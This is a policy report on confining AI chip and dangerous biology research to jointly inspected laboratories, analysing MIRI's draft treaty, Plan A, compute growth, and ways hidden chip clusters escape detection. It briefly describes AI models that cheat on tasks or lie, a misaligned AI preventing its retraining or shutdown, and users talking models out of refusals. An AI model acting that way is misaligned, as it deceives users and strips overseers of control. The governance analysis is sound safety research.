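# Confining high-risk AI hardware and biology research to jointly verified laboratories

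## What the proposal is and what it would restrict

Several proposals for slowing the development of very capable AI would move certain research into jointly verified laboratories, where rival states (in practice the United States and China) can each check the equipment and activities. An AI system that can speed up the design of better AI chips, or help with biology that could start a pandemic, would do that work only in these laboratories. The public would keep AI for writing, programming, medical questions and most science, but these systems would either lack the skills for the confined work or refuse to use them.

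No such laboratory for AI hardware research appears to exist. So far the idea exists only in draft agreements and scenarios, each covering part of it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would restrict research on AI chips. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A, under which AI research continues in data centres that both powers inspect.

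### The basic terms

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computers adjust the parameters until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. Both take compute, which can mean either computing capacity or the amount of calculation a job requires. The unit for the amount of calculation is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation.

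The H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip, is a common unit for counting chips of different speeds. Scher and colleagues set it at 990 trillion operations per second. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). At full rated speed, a thousand H100s would take roughly 47 days to do this, and sixteen, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take eight years. Both would take longer in practice, because chips run well below their rated speed in real training. This is why rules about AI often start with large collections of chips.

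Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The MIRI draft's test is whether the system could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control that humans could not take back. Hardware matters to both because more compute speeds up AI progress, and an AI that designs better chips increases the available compute.

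### A model, a use, a field or a place

A government that wants to keep AI away from dangerous research can restrict four things. It can limit what a model can do, no matter who has it. It can leave the model's abilities intact and forbid certain uses. It can ban or license a whole field of research, which restricts human researchers as well as AI. Or it can allow the research and limit where it happens.

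| What the rule restricts | Example for chips | Example for biology |
|---|---|---|
| A model | No public model may score above a set level on tests of chip design | Developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of a public model's training |
| A use | A public model that could lay out an AI chip refuses to do so | A company watches for users who want help with a biological weapon and blocks them |
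| A field | A state bans work on more efficient AI chips, with or without AI | A state bans attempts to build mirror life, organisms made from mirror images of life's normal molecules |
| A place | Engineers may test new AI chips only at an inspected site | Scientists may work with live smallpox virus only at two named laboratories |

Most of these are illustrations, but the smallpox rule already exists, and many AI companies already monitor for users who seek biological weapons. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how comprehensive this monitoring is.

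Each kind of rule has a different weakness. Limiting a model's abilities would also weaken skills the public wants, because skill at chip design grows out of skill at programming, mathematics and physics. Limits on use depend on the model refusing forbidden requests, and users can still talk current models out of refusing fairly easily. These limits also fail once a developer publishes a model's parameters, since anyone with modest resources can then retrain it to stop refusing. A ban on a field requires researchers and officials to agree on what it covers. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* considers a plan to make AI research as taboo as human cloning, and predicts that the line between legitimate and forbidden work would be fuzzy enough to cause much more conflict than the cloning taboo does.

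Confining the research to approved laboratories would keep its benefits and give inspectors a definite set of sites, equipment and staff to check. But it would also ban the research everywhere else. Inspecting those laboratories would achieve nothing if an engineer could do the same work in an ordinary office with an AI system that anyone can rent. To work, the proposal therefore needs to prohibit the research outside approved sites and limit public AI models or their uses.

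### What would go inside and what would stay open

AI hardware research covers work on designing or manufacturing better chips, memory and interconnects for AI. It includes designing circuits that do more calculations per second or per unit of electricity, making those circuits on silicon, and developing the machines that make them. It also includes work on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and on packaging, which joins processor and memory into one tightly connected unit. The definition would also have to cover new kinds of computer, such as chips that calculate with light, because a ban on better versions of today's chips would otherwise redirect effort towards their successors. Scher and colleagues address a similar problem by defining AI chips to include hardware intended for other purposes that could be adapted.

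Work on ordinary electronics would stay unrestricted, so a phone maker could go on designing phone chips and a carmaker its controllers. Finished AI chips are easy to distinguish from these because they have much more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of an AI's computing time. Price is also a rough guide. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay defending Plan A, puts the price of one H100 AI chip at $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. Research is harder to sort than products. Phone chips and AI chips are made with the same factory processes, and a method for making smaller transistors would improve both. Any agreement would have to decide whether that method counts as phone research or AI hardware research, and the decision would have large commercial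 consequences.

High-risk biology research means work whose results or products could cause a pandemic or comparable harm if someone released or misused them. Examples include altering a virus so that it spreads more easily between people, rebuilding an extinct pathogen from its genetic sequence, and making mirror life, which immune systems might fail to recognise. The threshold is deliberately high because a rule covering every experiment that could conceivably be misused would restrict most biology research. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* similarly advises the US government to put pandemic-level risks first when it tests AI models, because nobody can test for every capability that might lead to a harmful accident or attack.

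Medical diagnosis, ordinary drug discovery and crop research would therefore remain outside. Scher and colleagues also list diagnostics and drug discovery as work to encourage, and their draft restricts research on AI and its hardware, not biology. But a definition based on outcomes can be hard to apply in the laboratory, because a team engineering a virus to carry a healthy gene into a patient's cells uses many of the same techniques as a team making a virus more harmful. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, noting that technology good enough to cure cancer could also produce bioweapons or mirror life.

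### Why the two fields go together, and where they part

Both AI hardware and biology research can produce results that spread and cannot be recalled. A released pathogen replicates, and once a rival has a copy of a genetic sequence, a chip layout or a recipe for a manufacturing step, no treaty can remove it.

The parallel with a pathogen is looser for the chips themselves, which do not multiply and which a government could in principle collect and crush. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that this is unlikely in practice, because by the time anyone regrets the extra hardware, reversing course will mean destroying enormously valuable data centres and factories, and their owners and users will resist. He concludes that adding hardware later is much easier than removing it. On this view, hardware advances are hard to reverse more for economic and political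 reasons than for physical ones.

Controlling AI hardware would be very different from controlling biology research. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. China is building its own supply chain, so the list of sites will grow, but inspectors could still visit every important one because leading chip factories are hard to hide.

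Design is the exception within hardware, because a chip designer needs software and computers and can work almost anywhere. But the designer cannot test whether a new chip works, or make it in quantity, without one of those few factories. Monitoring the factories will therefore catch a forbidden design when it is first made into a chip, possibly after years of secret design work.

Biology has no such bottleneck. Universities, hospitals and companies run very large numbers of laboratories, and work on a dangerous microbe can fit into a few rooms that look ordinary from the street. An agreement on AI can also survive missing some chips, because training a leading model takes thousands. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a rival would need more than a decade to turn the missing 1.5 percent into a decisive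 advantage. An agreement on biology has no comparable margin, because one missed laboratory or vial could be enough to start an outbreak of a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

The case for including biology in the scheme is stronger for the AI used in biology than for laboratory work. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. If the most capable AI for biology needs such a data centre, inspectors can monitor it there, even though they could never monitor every laboratory that might use its answers. This may not remain true for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a system that needs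 a thousand chips today would need about four after five years, which anybody could hide. Their draft restricts research on AI algorithms largely for this reason.

### Why rivals would want to look

If the United States and China merely promised each other to stop improving AI chips outside agreed sites, a government that kept its word might not learn that the other was cheating until the other's AI had pulled ahead, perhaps too far to catch. Each government knows that the other has the same temptation to cheat, so even one that would prefer nobody to do the research has a reason to continue it in secret. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. Astral Codex Ten describes the remedy as a deal that is worth having even if the other party tries as hard as it can to break it. Inspection at fixed sites goes some way towards such a deal. Each state can see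 what happens inside the sites, and similar work discovered anywhere else is evidence of a breach, without a long argument about what the work was for. Foreign inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets, a risk the MIRI draft openly accepts. The arrangement would not require a world regulator. In Kokotajlo's version, each country governs its own companies and the other countries check.

### Stopping the research or watching it

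The proposals all call for checks, but for different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to hold AI well short of superintelligence, for decades if necessary, and would ban some chip research and monitor the rest. Plan A would let compute and AI-assisted industry keep growing under joint inspection, with the industry in monitored zones. It is also the plan that covers biology, because those zones are meant to contain all kinds of dangerous technology. Davidson leans towards banning new compute and chip factories, at least at first, while AI improves slowly through better software.

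The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, mentions other, less developed ideas. These include an indefinite halt to frontier AI, a treaty to limit the number of AI chips, and domestic regulation followed by an international deal. Another is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many states share, in which one international project would develop the most advanced AI and the law would keep everyone else well behind. This is the closest of these ideas to a shared laboratory, though it would work on AI models rather than chips or viruses.

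Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if the deal collapsed. Years of monitored hardware research would leave the former partners with far more compute for a race than they had at the start. A halt avoids that build-up, but it delays or gives up much of what the research could have produced, and governments may tire of it sooner.

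## How faster AI hardware could lead to an AI takeover

The case for confining AI hardware research starts from the problem of alignment, which means giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of parameters automatically, and engineers cannot set a particular goal by hand afterwards. Developers already find models that cheat on tasks or lie to users despite efforts to prevent this. While AI is less capable than people, a developer who finds such a fault can retrain the model or switch it off. A takeover becomes possible if, before anyone notices the fault, a system with the wrong goals becomes capable enough to prevent retraining or shutdown.

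Better hardware could speed up AI progress, leaving people less time to notice if an AI has bad goals, though the hardware does not cause those goals. It could also let a government or company build a dangerous system where no inspector would find it.

### How AI could speed up its own development

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI improving the inputs to its own development. Software is the quickest of these inputs to improve. An AI that finds a better way to train models makes the next model more capable on the same chips, and that model may find further improvements. Small experiments take hours or days and a full training run takes months, but once a method works, its owner can copy it to another data centre almost at once.

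Improvements in chip design take longer to have an effect. An AI might find a layout that does more calculations per unit of electricity, but a factory needs months to turn a finished design into working chips, and longer to make enough of them to fill a data centre. Expanding chip production is slower still. AI systems and robots could help build more factories, lithography machines and power stations, but today each of these takes years. Once built, though, a factory keeps adding chips for as long as it runs.

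*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the case for this kind of acceleration is more robust than most people realise. It assumes an AI that can do a human worker's job and leaves open whether or when one will exist.

Progress in a feedback loop can speed up, stay steady or slow down, depending on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI becomes twice as good at research in one year, and the improved AI needs only six months for the next doubling, three months for the one after, and so on. The intervals add up to two years, so progress would become extremely fast before the end of the second year and continue until it met some physical limit. But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each doubling is twice as hard as the last, the better AI only keeps pace and every doubling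 takes a year. If the difficulty rises faster, progress slows down.

Nobody knows which of these cases applies to AI software. Progress might slow, in part because researchers have to test their ideas and tests use compute. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would soon have to wait their turn. Tom Davidson, in his Forethought essay on Plan A, accepts that a shortage of compute might prevent a software-driven explosion. Faster hardware would remove that constraint, so it matters even to people who expect the dangerous progress to come from software.

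The main reason to doubt that hardware itself could see runaway growth is that factories take a long time to build. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the world's AI compute used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold. The forecast expects this to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of lithography machines. In Plan A's scenario, by Davidson's reading of its supplement, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then roughly 1.6-fold a year until 2040. Plan A assumes that AI and robots do much of the building, which probably explains much of the difference. No AI has yet built a chip factory, so there is little evidence on how much time they could save.

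### Dry tinder

Slow factories are less of an obstacle if they have years to work. Davidson uses the term "dry tinder" for compute that accumulates during a slowdown and would speed up AI progress if the slowdown ended. Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030, on the brink of an intelligence explosion, while letting compute keep growing. Davidson calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040.

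In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute used for training had grown about fourfold a year. Five years of growth at that rate would multiply compute by 1,024 (4⁵). Work that once took a year (8,760 hours) and depended only on compute would then take about eight and a half hours.

Research would speed up by less than the increase in compute. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Some calculations have to be done in order, so a thousand chips cannot do them a thousand times faster. Researchers also have to collect data, repair faults and wait for equipment. Suppose that only 5 percent of a year's work, about 18 days, does not depend on compute. With 1,024 times the compute, the other 95 percent would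 take about eight hours, but the whole job would still take more than 18 days, a speed-up of about twentyfold.

The AI Futures Project uses a different rule of thumb, which Davidson adopts: each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies that rule to three growth rates, alongside the simple sum.

| Growth in compute each year | Compute after five years | Time for a year of work that depends only on compute | Time under the fivefold rule |
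|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (past growth in training compute) | 1,024 times | 8.6 hours | 3 days |
| 2.2-fold (recent growth in world AI compute) | 52 times | 7 days | 23 days |
| 1.25-fold (expected by 2031) | 3 times | 4 months | 5½ months |

The effect of faster hardware depends heavily on how quickly computing power grows. If the lithography shortage is as bad as Europe 2031 predicts, five years of hardware buildup would roughly halve the length of an intelligence explosion. If growth returns to fourfold a year, the same buildup would compress a year of progress into three or four days.

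For Plan A, Davidson calculates that an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast after a breakdown in 2033 and about 600 times as fast after one in 2040. A year's progress would then take about two weeks in the first case and about a day in the second. The 2040 figure is much less certain, because it extends the fivefold rule across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, which is beyond anyone's experience. If 5 percent of the work does not depend on compute, a year's progress would take at least 18 days, however much hardware was available. Even 18 days would give people very little time to test a series of increasingly capable systems and decide whether to continue.

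A faster explosion would also give inspectors less time to respond to cheating. Inspectors who discover it within a week have plenty of time if the cheater needs a year to gain an advantage, but are too late if the cheater needs only a day. Davidson thinks this could make the pause unstable, because a government that fears its rival might finish within a week has a reason to start first. More companies and countries would also be able to cheat during the 2030s, as they acquired enough compute. The stockpile would include software, since Plan A would have companies publish their new algorithms even when the rules forbid anyone to use them, and a cheater could start using them all at once.

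Hardware research during a pause can also make AI progress faster if the pause ends. An agreement could in principle allow the research and forbid manufacturing, but the designs would remain. If the agreement failed, each state would start by making the best chip it had a design for, rather than the best chip from the year the pause began. Inspecting the laboratory would not prevent this, because it would happen even if everybody had followed the rules.

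The added risk from faster hardware depends on how dangerous an ordinary intelligence explosion would be. Davidson points out that if such an explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster cannot make things much worse. He is more worried about the case in which AI would otherwise have developed without an explosion and with a 10 percent risk of extinction, because the extra compute could then create a new danger. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk from future AI at around 10 percent. The argument should therefore be most persuasive to people who are fairly hopeful about AI, while people who expect disaster anyway need another reason to restrict hardware.

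Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Plan A and largely endorses it, doubts that speed is a major cause of the risk. He expects the outcome to depend more on how much people know about alignment when an intelligence explosion starts. That knowledge should grow during a slowdown, so an explosion in 2040 might be safer than one in 2030 despite being much faster. He adds that an explosion would not necessarily run at top speed, because people and AI systems would have some influence over its pace.

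His first point seems right, though incomplete, and it means that nobody can work out the change in risk from the change in speed alone. A method that reliably aligned each new system would help far more than a few extra months. But during a slowdown, people learn from the AI systems they have at the time. An explosion would soon produce systems unlike those, and people would then need time to find out whether the old methods still worked. His second point is weaker in the situation that worries Davidson, because two states racing after a broken agreement would both find it hard to slow down.

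Abundant compute can also help with safety by letting developers run very large models that reason in written language, which people can read and check. When compute is scarce, developers have more reason to build compact models that reason in internal numbers nobody can follow. Davidson considers this a serious advantage of growth through hardware. He still leans towards pausing hardware first but is not sure which course is safer.

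### Chips that inspectors could not find

Faster hardware would also make an agreement harder to check. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. How well the ban could be checked therefore depends partly on how long 16 chips would need for a run of that size.

An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at 40 percent of that speed, a reasonable assumption for real training, would complete about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take 156 million seconds, or about five years. The model would be out of date long before a secret project of this size finished training it, and somebody might report the project during those five years.

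If each chip were ten times as fast, sixteen of them would finish training in six months. If the rule counts computing capacity, the permitted amount would fall to 1.6 chips, so inspectors would have to worry about anyone who owned two. The chips would need more memory as well as more speed, because training requires quick access to a model's parameters and many intermediate results. This is one reason to include memory in the definition of AI hardware research.

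Several published models have already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training, so a run of that size would not by itself produce a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The example illustrates how faster chips would let a smaller group reach the dangerous amount, whatever that amount turns out to be.

The size of that group matters because inspectors are much better at finding large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how detection fails as a hidden site shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs water-cooled machinery that looks too large for the building. A program that searches satellite pictures for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the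 cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Sales records help only partly. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Their threshold of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

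Large computing sites can be detected by their heat and electricity use, so energy efficiency matters more than speed for hiding one. If a new chip is ten times as fast but uses ten times the power, a site with the same total capacity needs fewer chips but uses just as much electricity and gives off just as much heat. If the chip does ten times the work for the same power, a site equal to 10,000 H100s needs only one megawatt, which makes it hard to distinguish from a supermarket by its heat and electricity use.

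The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved more slowly than their speed. By Nvidia's published figures for one common kind of arithmetic, its A100 chip of 2020 performed 312 trillion operations a second using 400 watts. The B200, announced in 2024, performed about 2,250 trillion using 1,000 watts. Speed rose about 1.6-fold a year, and work done per watt about 1.3-fold. If these rates continued, chips would become ten times as fast in about five years and ten times as efficient in about nine. Both rates are well below the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI found in training compute, because companies also bought many more chips and ran them for longer. A ban on hardware research would therefore leave much of the growth in computing power in place unless it also limited how many chips factories made.

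A sudden improvement would be harder to prepare for. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, has a programme that aims to cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold. A gain of that size would take about 26 years at 1.3-fold a year. Such programmes often fall short of their goals. But if this one succeeded, and power use fell as much as cost, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would use about as much electricity as a home charger for an electric car.

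States that agreed to track new chips could prevent some of this. If inspectors followed every chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose, the only chips outside these centres would be those hidden before the agreement began. Better designs would not make those old chips faster. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a hidden collection loses value over time. While tracking works, anyone breaking the agreement would benefit from new hardware mainly by smuggling it. Smuggling becomes easier as chips get faster, because fewer are needed for the same computing power.

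Tracking would also have to cover more kinds of chip as ordinary products improved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming processors have the same computing power as 33 H100s. About 50 would match the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft allows. If gaming processors became ten times as fast, five would be enough, and governments would have to track home computers. Secret factories might eventually become possible if a dangerous system needed only chips simple enough to make in a small plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is unlikely in the next few years, and expect hidden data centres to become a problem well before hidden factories.

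### Better algorithms on old chips

Better algorithms make old chips more useful. The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite comes from a study of language models by Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved about every eight months. Their range was five to fourteen months, or a gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Over five years, the faster rate would cut the computation needed about 4,000-fold, and the slower rate about 20-fold.

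The next table shows how long a hidden project would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today. It assumes two years of threefold progress and the tenfold faster chips.

| Chips | Algorithms | Time with sixteen chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Today's | 5 years | About 80 |
| Ten times as fast | Today's | 6 months | 8 |
| H100 | Two years better | 6½ months | 9 |
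| Ten times as fast | Two years better | 20 days | 1 |

At the recent pace, chips take five years to become ten times faster. Two years of progress in algorithms would help a hidden project almost as much as that speedup. The project would not need to smuggle anything, because it could use the better algorithms on old chips as soon as somebody learned the method. On these figures, progress in algorithms currently threatens inspection more than progress in hardware does.

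Algorithmic progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to Ho and colleagues. Scher and colleagues worry that a similar discovery would give inspectors little warning. They also raise the possibility that an entirely different kind of AI could need far less computation. If someone found a way to build superintelligence on a few ordinary computers, limits on hardware would come too late, even if the inspected laboratories had kept their secrets.

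Until such a discovery, confining hardware research still reduces the danger, because gains in hardware and algorithms multiply each other. If better algorithms make every chip a hundred times as useful, a state that has held its rivals to a tenth of the hardware still faces a tenth of the danger it otherwise would. Scarce compute also slows the search for better algorithms, because researchers have fewer chips on which to test their ideas. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that a country outside the agreement could eventually make up for its lack of chips with better algorithms, but expects this to take a state with little compute many years.

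An agreement could also try to make software progress less useful to cheats. Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that only work well with very large amounts of compute, and designing software and chips together so that the best programs run badly on other chips. He would combine these measures with better security, because he expects software to leak more easily than hardware. Designing software and chips together would require some hardware research to continue, so an inspected laboratory would be useful even under his proposal to pause hardware growth.

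Limits on hardware and algorithms could delay when a dangerous system fits on equipment that anyone can hide, but perhaps not for ever. Astral Codex Ten warns that once ordinary university equipment can train a dangerous AI, a deal between states that do not trust each other becomes impossible, because anybody might have a few suitable computers. It suggests that some modest measures could slow this down, but that stopping it completely could require authoritarian measures or much slower economic growth. Plan A's supporters would therefore use the delay to solve alignment within a couple of decades.

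## MIRI's draft treaty: banning and monitoring chip research

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model and restricts research that would undo that limit, including research on chips. The team published it in November 2025 and later revised it. It closely resembles an earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two drafts have almost the same rules on chip research but would put different governments in charge of enforcing them.

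### Limits on training and on unmonitored chips

Both drafts ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of a finished model, including models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. No treaty could recall the published models, so the limit on further training aims only to prevent anyone from improving them much.

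To get permission for a training run under MIRI's version, a developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and estimate the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. The book's version is more lenient, because the developer may go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days.

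Anyone whose chips have more combined capacity than 16 H100s must keep them at a declared, monitored site. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast network links or work together on a task. MIRI's revised draft also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, to hinder training a model across many small clusters. The book's draft has no memory limit. A note to it describes 16 chips as twice the number the book calls clearly safe, but probably still safe for some time.

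Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The earlier estimate was five years because it assumed more precise arithmetic, which halves an H100's speed, and slightly more idle time. On their assumptions, the same chips would pass the 10²³ limit on further training in about ten weeks. A small group with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore break that limit fairly easily, and inspectors might never know unless somebody told them. The team describes all these numbers as best guesses that need more study.

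Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked each chip from the factory to a declared site. The United States and China could agree to cap annual production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Sales of chipmaking machines between members would need the consent of both governments, because a machine can keep producing chips for years after its owner leaves the agreement. Existing designs would stay in production, and the research rules would determine whether better ones replaced them.

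### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII lists the research that members would have to ban or monitor. MIRI's version and the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* list the same hardware research but different software research.

| Research | MIRI's draft | The book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Methods that would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute needed | Any method that would make leading models more capable or more efficient |
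| Training across many sites | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites or help people evade the compute limits | All such methods, and any designed for consumer hardware |
| AI that does not use machine learning | Restricted if it would advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification | All research |
| Chip manufacturing | Advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components | The same |
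| Chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | The same |

The manufacturing clause helps keep inspection workable, because simpler manufacturing methods could let someone make chips outside the few factories that inspectors can watch. Since the clause includes components, it would presumably cover high-bandwidth memory as well as processors. The design clause would stop chips from becoming more efficient, because more efficient chips would make a hidden data centre harder to find.

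MIRI's draft restricts new training methods only if their effect would be significant or dramatic, but it has no such threshold for chips. Read literally, the chip design clause covers a chip that is one percent more efficient. The article's opening sentence might exclude such a small gain, because it limits the whole article to research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. To apply that limit, someone would have to decide how much a better chip contributes to either.

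The article also permits and encourages AI research for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. This exemption would not help chip engineers much, because a chip that runs a medical model faster will usually run a general-purpose model faster too. The exemption also doesn't settle whether researchers could develop a new method for making smaller transistors. Read literally, the manufacturing clause restricts that method even if a phone company paid for the research and never intended to make an AI chip.

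### Controlled and prohibited research

Restricted research would fall into two tiers, controlled and prohibited. Governments could allow controlled research if they monitored it and opened it to international review. They would have to prevent prohibited research, which the book's draft calls banned research. They also could not fund, host, publish or teach it, or supply tools for it, in another country. A company could not avoid the rule by hiring an engineer abroad who worked remotely on chips in a third country.

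Neither draft assigns any topic to a tier. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that Article VIII bans the design of better AI chips, but the article itself would allow such work to continue as controlled research. If chip design were prohibited, a jointly verified laboratory would have no chip research to do. If it were controlled, a government could confine the work to a few sites and admit foreign inspectors, although the draft does not require designated sites.

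A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would classify research, answer scientists' questions and move the boundaries as technology changed. It would belong to a technical body overseen by an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either country could veto a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could extend the restrictions immediately, but the extension would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

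The book's draft has a council of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states, which would decide most questions by majority. China or the United States could therefore lose a vote on prohibiting a promising new kind of chip, whereas under MIRI's draft either could block the prohibition. The veto weakens the rules, but the agreement would be worthless without these two countries, and neither is likely to join a body that can outvote it on its own technology.

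### How Article IX would check compliance

Under Article IX, each government would appoint an agency to keep in touch with scientists working close to restricted topics, explain the rules and punish violations. Scher and colleagues mention fines and imprisonment under American nuclear secrecy law as a precedent.

Since a government might protect its own scientists, foreign officials would also check on them. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in a neighbouring field. They could also place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. A scientist's own government could observe the interview to help prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but a scientist who knew about a secret state project would be unlikely to reveal it with that government present.

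The division could also track where these scientists worked. *Article IX* in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would track their whereabouts as well, which MIRI's version does not mention. If employment records showed that forty specialists in chip memory had left their jobs in one year and none had appeared at another company, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they had gone.

Tracking individuals is more practical in AI software than in chipmaking. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. The main chip companies employ nearly a million people, though the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. The team suggests that monitoring the companies would be cheaper than monitoring the people, because a few engineers who left could not build a chip factory on their own.

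Scientists may also make a restricted discovery by accident. An engineer who wants a phone battery to last longer might find a circuit that halves the electricity an AI chip uses. Article IX would have each government provide a secure way to report and contain such discoveries, and share the reports with the Research Controls division. But another article requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. If an American engineer's report described the circuit, China would get the design. Governments would then have a reason to discourage reporting, and the reports that did arrive would spread the discoveries they were meant to contain. A report could state only the type of discovery and its likely effect, but the draft does not specify this.

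A government that suspected a hidden project could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 visits a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. In the book's draft, a majority of the council's 15 members could order the visit. A government that blocked an inspection would look guilty and might face sanctions, but its rival would still not know what was at the site.

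### What makes research verifiable

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could detect violations of a research ban, but leaves open exactly which research to ban. Detection is difficult partly because early research needs few chips. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in a small test fail at a larger scale, so people trying to advance the most capable AI would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

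Probably tens of thousands of people now have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. Copies of an AI are much harder to find than people, especially if the model can run on consumer hardware. But closely monitoring an AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person.

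A ban would also discourage most scientists and investors, even without inspections. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the estimate speculative. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress fell in proportion, ten years of illegal research would achieve as much as one year of legal research does now.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a ban, grouped by what they target.

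| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations that could easily do banned research | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, monitoring of chip design software and chip factories |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training runs for new methods, checks on what people use AI models to do |
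| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research, better protection of trade secrets |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last row, would make cheating less likely without producing evidence of it.

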